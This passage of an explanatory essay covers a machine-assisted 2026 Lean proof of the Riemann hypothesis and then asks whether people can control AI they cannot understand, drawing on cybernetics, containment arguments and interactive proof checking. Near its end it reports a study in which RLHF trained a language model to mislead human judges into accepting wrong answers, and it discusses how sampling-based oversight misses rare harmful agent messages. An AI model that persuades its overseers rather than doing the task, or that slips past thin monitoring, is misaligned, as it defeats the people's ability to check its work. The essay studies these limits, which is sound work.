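The sample is large enough to rule out luck, but these players weren't in an experiment, and many practised with programs much like the one that graded them. Someone who memorised a program's opening moves would score well without knowing why they were good. In both chess and Go, there is better evidence that people can use a machine's discoveries than that they understand them as the machine does.

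### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians received a far longer computer proof than Appel and Haken's. It concerned a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum has a value when s is a complex number with a real part above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

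These zeros determine how much the frequency of prime numbers differs from what is expected. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below one million can't be more than about 550, and in general the error can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. Mathematicians had proved many other results by assuming the hypothesis.

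Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started serious work on the problem with Claude on 6 October and had a proof by 16 November, according to HeadTopics (2026), a Japanese news site. He began with a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation, N, by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero m times over,

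N ≤ d/m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at every solution leaves room for at most 100 solutions.

Stepanov used calculus to show that the zeros repeat, but this technique doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". In Humphreys's terms, those parts of the proof were opaque even to Alpöge, who published it.

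On 20 November Alpöge released a four-page statement and 17,374,215 lines of code, but no conventional paper. He said that a machine-written draft for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the number. Within days he explained that it was a joke, but some newspapers still treated it as fact in December. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* also quotes his description of the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

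### What the computers checked

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, which spell out every step so that a small program called the kernel can check it. The kernel applies a fixed set of logical rules. If a proof has established A, and also that A implies B, the kernel accepts B. It rejects any step that its rules don't allow, however plausible the step looks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this makes the kernel very different from Claude, which is statistical and can be persuasively wrong.

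Code that the kernel accepts may still fail to prove the famous theorem. Its author may, for example, have stated a slightly different theorem or assumed something that still needs a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, explains that a Lean author who lacks a proof can write the command "sorry" and carry on. Lean users had already stated the Riemann hypothesis with "sorry" in place of a proof.

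On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main public library, jointly endorsed the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT published detailed checks. HeadTopics reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof used only three basic assumptions, all standard in Lean. He also confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, along with a generalised version for related functions.

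Sutherland also ran other proof checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A third reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after he raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

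The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but people also have to trust the programs' shared definition of Riemann's conjecture. The definition is short: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist can check that this matches the conjecture in a few minutes, without reading any of the 17.4 million lines.

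On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Masullo's proof was much easier to read than Alpöge's but much harder to check. Mathematicians were still going through it when Understanding AI reported on both proofs, and ČT24, a Czech news channel, described experts as fairly sceptical.

### From 17.4 million lines to six pages

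Reading Alpöge's original code at one line every ten seconds would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. He also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reports that the short version keeps the five main statements of the original and has passed independent checks.

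Other people wrote explanations in ordinary mathematical language. The table is based on ten seconds per line, ten minutes per page and a 40-hour week.

| Version | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original code | 17.4 million lines | 24 years |
| Sernau and colleagues' more readable code | about 300,000 lines | 21 weeks |
| Sernau and colleagues' shortest code | about 76,000 lines | 5 weeks |
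| Exposition by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | 7 weeks |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | 5 weeks |
| Note by Olga Holtz | 6 pages | 1 hour |

These times cover only reading, and working through a hard argument takes far longer. At ten minutes a line, even the shortest code would take more than six years to work through. A team could divide the work, but each member would follow only part of the proof.

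The original length was a poor measure of how difficult the ideas were. Sernau and colleagues removed 99.6% of the lines without losing the main results. People can also understand a proof that has an unreadable formal version, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes news that Claude had completed a formal proof of that theorem in eleven days, using some fourteen million lines. Andrew Wiles's proof, which specialists have understood since the 1990s, takes up about 130 pages together with a companion paper.

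The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which may be why Lean users have formalised few theorems from that field. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED Japan that mathematicians could probably cut the Riemann proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

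Shortening a proof can also make it harder to read. Sernau's more readable code is about 300,000 lines long, while his shortest is about 76,000. The extra length presumably comes from names, comments and intermediate results, which help a reader follow the proof but don't help a kernel check it. A person who wants to understand the proof may learn more from the longer version.

### What the short accounts leave out

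Rubinstein explained the main argument in 15 steps. It connects the primes with elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, and with theta functions, which are sums built from the square numbers. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be both highly divisible and limited in size. In the simplest example of this conflict, a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000, so it can only be zero. The repeated zeros of Stepanov's polynomial conflict with its degree in much the same way.

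A reader can follow this idea in a minute and still be unable to prove the theorem, because the hard part is constructing objects with both properties and showing that the limits are tight enough. Mathematicians can use Rubinstein's steps to find where to look in the proof, but most of the detailed argument is still in the Lean code.

Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published her six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on 2 December. MeteoWeb (2026), an Italian science site, describes it in some detail. Holtz shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from an inequality about a weighted sum over certain primes. She evaluates the sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) and gives the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power. For instance, the distance from 10⁴ to 11⁴ is 4,641, and the weight is 4,000.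 Each value therefore stands for all the numbers up to the next fourth power.

The rest of her argument has the form of a proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose that ζ has a zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, whose real part isn't ½.
2. That zero would make the weighted sum swing up and down, and some of the upward swings would be very large.
3. If the inequality holds, the sum stays below a limit that those swings would break.
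4. So if the inequality holds, there is no such zero.

In six pages, Holtz proves that the inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, using only results that mathematicians knew before 20 November. She doesn't prove the inequality itself, which is most of the difficulty. MeteoWeb explains that this proof remains in the Lean code, where it needs the long chain of transformations that Alpöge and Claude devised. A reader who took the six pages for a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have an illusion of explanatory depth.

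AI also did some of the explaining. Claude helped shorten the code, and Holtz wrote her note with help from ChatGPT. Root.cz reports that AI contributed heavily to the two long expositions, and that nobody had yet completed an independent human review of them. So the shortening is weak evidence that people could have made the proof readable on their own, and better evidence that machines can help people understand what other machines have found.

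This help is risky because a language model may describe the proof wrongly in fluent prose, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described its own method of addition. The kernel won't catch such an error, since it checks only the code. A mathematician can compare a suspicious passage with the matching lines of Lean, which no one could do with a person's account of a private thought, but someone has to make that comparison for every passage that matters.

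### Checking, following and understanding why

Checking a proof means establishing that every step is correct, and a computer can now do this without help. A person who follows a proof sees for themselves how each step leads to the next. Before computers, mathematicians usually checked a proof by following it, so the two were easy to confuse. Someone who also understands why the theorem is true can name the idea that makes the proof work, say where the proof would fail if an assumption changed, and use the idea on other problems.

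The mathematician Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of getting from a correct proof to this kind of understanding. It includes finding simpler arguments, connecting them to what people already know and explaining them to others. Human authors traditionally did much of this work while looking for the proof. When a machine finds the proof, mathematicians may have to start digesting it only after they know it is correct.

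By early December, computers had thoroughly checked the Riemann proof. A few mathematicians understood its outline, but there was no good evidence that anyone had followed all of it. WIRED Japan quotes Saha's view that understanding a proof, unlike just knowing it exists, may lead to new conjectures and areas of mathematics. According to the Polish site Geekweek, the Oxford number theorist James Maynard said the proof gave him little for the time being because he had never doubted the hypothesis, though he expects a golden age for mathematics in the longer term.

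Maynard's comment is a little too pessimistic about what mathematicians gain from a proof they can't follow. Results that depend on the hypothesis become unconditional as soon as mathematicians accept it. For example, Xu (2026) shows in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* that if the hypothesis is true, at least 71.27% of the relevant zeros are simple (they don't repeat), up from the previous best of about 70.37% under the same condition. Anyone who accepts both Xu's argument and Alpöge's theorem can drop the condition without knowing how Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem.

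Mathematicians haven't settled whether to do so. Xu mentions Alpöge's announcement but still states the result as conditional. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites particular theorems in the Lean code and Sutherland's records of his checks, as a paper would normally cite a published proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, has stricter requirements, including publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge hadn't published a conventional paper by early December 2026, so the institute can't award the prize before December 2028. Its rules date from a time when mathematicians needed years to check such a proof, and the delay doesn't mean the institute denies that this one is correct.

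If a person could extend the method, that would be good evidence that they understood it, but such evidence is becoming harder to interpret. On 29 November the company Axiom Math said it had extended the proof to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that its code compiled and relied on three outside results that Axiom had declared. According to Root.cz, someone still had to confirm that the code stated those results correctly. Even if the extension is right, it will be evidence of human understanding only to the extent that people worked out how to make it, rather than a language model.

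Formal checking can also help people understand a proof when they do the formalising themselves. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a proof of his that hardly anyone else could judge. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it after half a year. Scholze wrote that the exercise taught him what made his argument work. Formalising it required some convex geometry, which showed him that the key step turned a problem about real numbers into one about whole numbers.

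Projects like this often use what Lean users call a blueprint. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a map of every formal statement in a proof and how the statements depend on each other. Volunteers used one to divide up the proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. A blueprint lets a reader find the main results and skip the rest, but the reader still has to work out why those results are the important ones.

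The kernel also can't answer every question that matters to mathematicians. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs* (2026) points out that it can't settle whether two teams have found the same proof, or how far a machine's argument is from a human one. These questions are about the ideas in a proof, and two proofs can share an idea even if they have no line of code in common.

### Too many results to digest

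Alpöge's proof was unreadable but thoroughly checked. Some of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 was readable but had not been checked as thoroughly. The company published 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI warned that those without a formal proof could contain errors, so mathematicians had to read them to find any mistakes.

Two of the manuscripts claimed upper limits on the real parts of the zeta function's zeros, one of 7/8 and the other a weaker 11/12. The zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on are symmetrical about the line with real part ½, so the 7/8 limit would confine them to a strip with real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would put them all on that line, and so implies both claims.

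A blog post by kwnorton (2026), *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, summarizes what was known about these two manuscripts in late October. Alexander Dunn, a Georgia Tech mathematician whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, believed that the 11/12 proof was correct. Although people had edited it for readability, he and others were still reviewing it more than two weeks after its date. Computers confirmed the far longer proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in a day because it was in a form they could check.

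If Alpöge's theorem is right, the limits of 7/8 and 11/12 hold even if OpenAI's proofs of them contain mistakes. Dunn and his colleagues may still learn something from those proofs, since a new method can be useful even after a stronger result supersedes what it proved.

The number of results is an obstacle separate from their difficulty. A mathematician who needed a month to digest each of the 706 would take almost 59 years. A few hundred specialists could do it in a few months, if they had the right knowledge and wanted to. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, doubts that this is fair. According to Geekweek, he believes the point of mathematics is to understand why things happen, and he warns that mass-producing results leaves the analysis to people who will get no credit for it.

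## Whether people can control what they do not understand

Mathematicians can use a theorem without following its proof if a computer has checked the proof. It is less clear whether people can safely use a machine they don't understand when it acts in the world. The usual argument that they can't goes as follows.

1. To control a system, people need a model of it.
2. People can build only models of limited complexity.
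3. Some AI systems will be too complex for any model that people can build.
4. So people won't be able to control those systems.

Control here means keeping outcomes within a range people accept, as a thermostat does with room temperature. It doesn't require predicting everything the system does. The argument draws on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, which began in the 1940s.

### Counting responses

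The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to offset the disturbances it faces. Ashby explains it with a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response the regulator can choose, and each cell is the resulting outcome. He assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

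| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | s |
| 2 | s | p |
| 3 | q | t |
| 4 | t | q |
| 5 | r | u |
| 6 | u | r |

A regulator that answers disturbances 1, 3 and 5 with A and the others with B limits the outcomes to p, q and r. No regulator with two responses can do better. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so it can cover at most two of the six disturbances. In general,

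number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

and 6/2 is 3. Holding the outcome at p whatever happened would take at least six responses. Like the odds of guessing a secret key, this limit comes from the task.

Having enough responses doesn't guarantee control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards control. For example, a night guard with a fire extinguisher can respond to a fire, but he won't if he is asleep.

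The regulator also needs information about which disturbance it faces. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, whose movements amount to 10 million bits of information a day. His ten signallers can send him only 576,000 bits a day, so he can't respond to everything the enemy does. By coincidence, a person who handles 10 bits a second would also handle 576,000 bits in 16 hours.

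This looks bad for people who want to control fast, complicated machines, but Ashby describes two ways to manage with fewer responses. The first, which *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering, works when many disturbances lead to the same outcome even if the regulator does nothing. If each outcome in the table could appear three times in a column, two responses might be enough to hold the outcome constant. Similarly, a program with a $100 spending limit might waste the money in thousands of ways, but its owner doesn't need a separate response to each.

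People can also set a target and leave a regulator to make the responses needed to meet it. A householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, and it adjusts the heating as the weather changes. Ashby shows that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target. But he assumes that the regulator will follow the target it is given, and people doubt that advanced AI would.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

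Ashby's law requires responses and information, but not an understanding of how the system works. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant tried to prove that good regulation also requires a model of the system. Their result is known as the good regulator theorem.

They consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together produce an outcome z. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

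H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if one outcome has a probability of 90%, and to 0 if one is certain.

An optimal regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If it sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by using one response more often and the other less. So all the responses it uses for an event must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing worse. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

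For a greenhouse, the rule might be to turn on the heater in frost, do nothing in mild weather and open the windows in heat. A gardener could follow it without knowing why greenhouses get warm. Under the theorem, even a rule that gives the same response to every event would count as a model, if that response always worked. Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that such a permissive definition covers systems that don't use an internal model.

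The theorem also proves less than its title claims. It covers only the simplest optimal regulators, as Conant and Ashby admit, so a more complicated one could do equally well without being a model. And it defines a good regulator as one that makes outcomes predictable, even if those outcomes are bad. A greenhouse that always stays at 60 degrees Celsius has a temperature entropy of zero, although that heat kills the plants.

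Later versions try to repair the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth complains that the theorem's title is misleading, since making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables. Wentworth then gives a condition, involving an information bottleneck (a limit on how much the regulator can carry forward from what it has observed), under which the simplest optimal regulator does have to build such a model internally.

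Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any system that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

None of these results supports the first premise in the form the argument needs. People often control things whose workings they don't understand. For example, most of the people who drew bicycle chains in impossible places could ride a bicycle. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) credits Ashby and the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the idea that people can change a system's inputs, observe its outputs, and so learn enough to control it.

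Testing is reliable only as long as the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. A program could behave well on every input except those containing one particular key of 128 binary digits, and nobody would find that key by trying inputs at random. Knowing how a system works is valuable partly because it lets people predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested.

### No test for every program

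*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no computer could reliably inspect an advanced machine for people who can't understand it themselves. The paper starts from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

If a test could always tell whether a program would eventually stop, a programmer could write a program that applies the test to itself. The program would run forever if the test predicted that it would stop, and stop if the test predicted that it would run forever, so the test would be wrong either way.

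Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm.

1. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people.
2. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
3. So a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem.
4. Nothing can solve the halting problem in every case, so there is no perfect test for harm.
5. A superintelligent machine could run any program, so no procedure can guarantee to contain it.

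The first four steps are sound. They are an instance of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system has the right aims.

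But step 4 only rules out a test that gives the right answer about *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone who reads the program can predict what it will do. The paper adds that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

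A test can also be safe without being complete if it approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Rice's theorem allows such a test, but the test may reject so many useful programs that nobody wants to use it.

Busy beavers show how much people can learn about particular programs. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, given a fixed number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used them in an earlier version of the paper to illustrate how hard containment would be. The best five-state program found by then stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled all the remaining cases with a formal proof.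 The six-state problem is still open.

### Programs built to be checked

Engineers can make a program easier to check by restricting what it does. The halting problem is hard because a program may run for any length of time, so a time limit helps. Anyone can check whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose requiring AI systems to stop after a finite number of steps. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But they argue that engineers could build models from a fixed set of operations already proved to be aligned.

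Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach. They say formal verification, which means proving that a program meets an exact description, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligent machine would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if we want the machine to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

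The researchers at CSER reply that a machine could be very capable without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

CSER's reply defeats the claim that mathematics rules out safe superintelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Engineers write a train scheduler line by line and can design it to be verified, whereas training sets the billions of numbers in a language model, and nobody chooses them to make verification easy. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Alfonseca told Synced (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", a much weaker claim than his paper's title.

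### Explanations that nobody could follow

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the machine's own explanations won't help either. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that an advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that it will be able to explain some decisions accurately, but that no person will fully understand those explanations.

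His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. The applicant would learn little from a list of all hundred facts and every weight in the network. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed to the decision.

Yampolskiy supports the first claim with a result about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without losing information. The same is true at every length. He treats a useful explanation as a shortened version of the machine's calculation, and concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than the calculation.

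The result about compression is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be shortened, not that the decisions people care about are among them. A network that predicts well has usually learned some regularity in the world, and people may be able to describe that regularity briefly.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind that has many more. But understanding a system doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A twelve-digit counter has a trillion states, and anyone can understand it from the rule that it goes up by one each time.

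His second claim, about explanations that no person could understand, partly relies on IQ. He predicts that people won't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score measures how a person compares with others, not how hard an idea is. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and far fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach it. No test could be calibrated at that level, so the number doesn't mark a limit on which ideas people can understand.

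He could still be right that such ideas exist. But he requires explanations to be completely accurate, and he accepts that people's explanations of themselves aren't either. Employers and courts still have some control over people whose decisions nobody can fully explain, so some control is possible without complete understanding. Their control is imperfect, and it helps that they know how people usually behave, knowledge that may not apply to machines.

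Yampolskiy also concedes that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than coming up with it. Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen and explains that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice can check the explanation by going through the opponent's possible replies. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play to check. Most people wouldn't have the patience to check them all, but a computer can do it almost at once.

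### Questioning a stronger prover

A school timetable, like the factors of 1,591, is easier to check than to find. A head teacher can quickly confirm that no class or teacher is in two rooms at once. It is much harder to check a claim that *no* timetable would meet all the school's requirements, because there may be no short proof of it.

Computer scientists have found a way to check such claims. In their model, a checker with limited time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. The checker may choose questions at random. IP is the set of problems for which the checker can verify the right answer this way, with only a tiny chance of being fooled. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Around 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the two sets are the same,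 or IP = PSPACE.

The method turns logic into arithmetic. Let x and y each stand for a statement, with the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The expression x + y − xy is then 1 when at least one of the statements is true and 0 when neither is. Adding up its values for all four combinations of x and y gives 3, the number of combinations that satisfy "x or y". Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4.

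1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send a false one whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's formula gives 15, while the true one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend 15.
3. The checker asks for the original expression with x = 7, written as a formula in y. The true formula is 7 − 6y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover needs values that add up to 15, and sends 14 − 13y.
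4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 5, and works out the original expression directly. It equals 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, but the prover's formula gives −51, so the checker knows that the prover lied.

Each formula is a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once, so a false formula agrees with the true one for at most one value of the random number. If the checker chooses from a million numbers, a cheating prover has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected in each round.

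Four combinations are easy to count directly, but 100 statements have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the checker still needs only 100 rounds. More complicated conditions give curves instead of straight lines, so the checker must choose from a larger range of numbers. Shamir extended the method to questions such as whether a player can force a win within a limited number of moves in a game like chess. The checker learns the answer but may not know what the winning strategy is or why it works.

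The theorem therefore counts against the idea that a weaker mind can't check a stronger one. It is about what is possible in principle, though, and the prover may need an impossible amount of computing power. In the example with 100 statements, a prover who added up every case would have to go through 10³⁰ combinations. Verifying a machine's claims also doesn't give people control over its actions, since it could answer every question truthfully and still do damage.

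### Aims that nobody can write down

The checker can translate "x or y" into arithmetic because the phrase has an exact meaning. Some useful requirements are just as exact, for instance that a program must never delete a file outside its own folder. Most human aims are less exact, and nobody has a formula for whether a medicine is safe, a law is fair or a report is honest. Even Alfonseca and colleagues assume in their argument that harming people is a specific operation a program can carry out, which makes harm far easier to define than it is.

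A formal description can also leave out something important. The 2016 version of their paper ends with Wiener's retelling of the story of the monkey's paw, a charm that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200. His son then dies in an accident at work, and the employer pays the father £200. A program that checked only whether the man received the money would report success.

When people can't state their aims exactly, they have to judge the results themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (released in 2024, published in 2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well people do this. They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a language model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a working program. Few people could have produced the answer or the program themselves in that time.

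The researchers then trained the model with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. The model became better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

These people might have caught more errors with more time, and the models are now old. But the result shows why checking an answer isn't always easier than finding one. A person's impression of an answer can change with how convincing it sounds, while a false timetable is just as easy to check when its author is persuasive.

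AI systems can produce more text than people have time to read. In August 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person reading one a minute would need 29 working weeks to read them all. Reading a random sample helps with common problems but not with rare ones. If 1% of 70,000 messages are suspicious, a sample of 700 will almost certainly include one, but if only a single message matters, the same sample will miss it 99% of the time.
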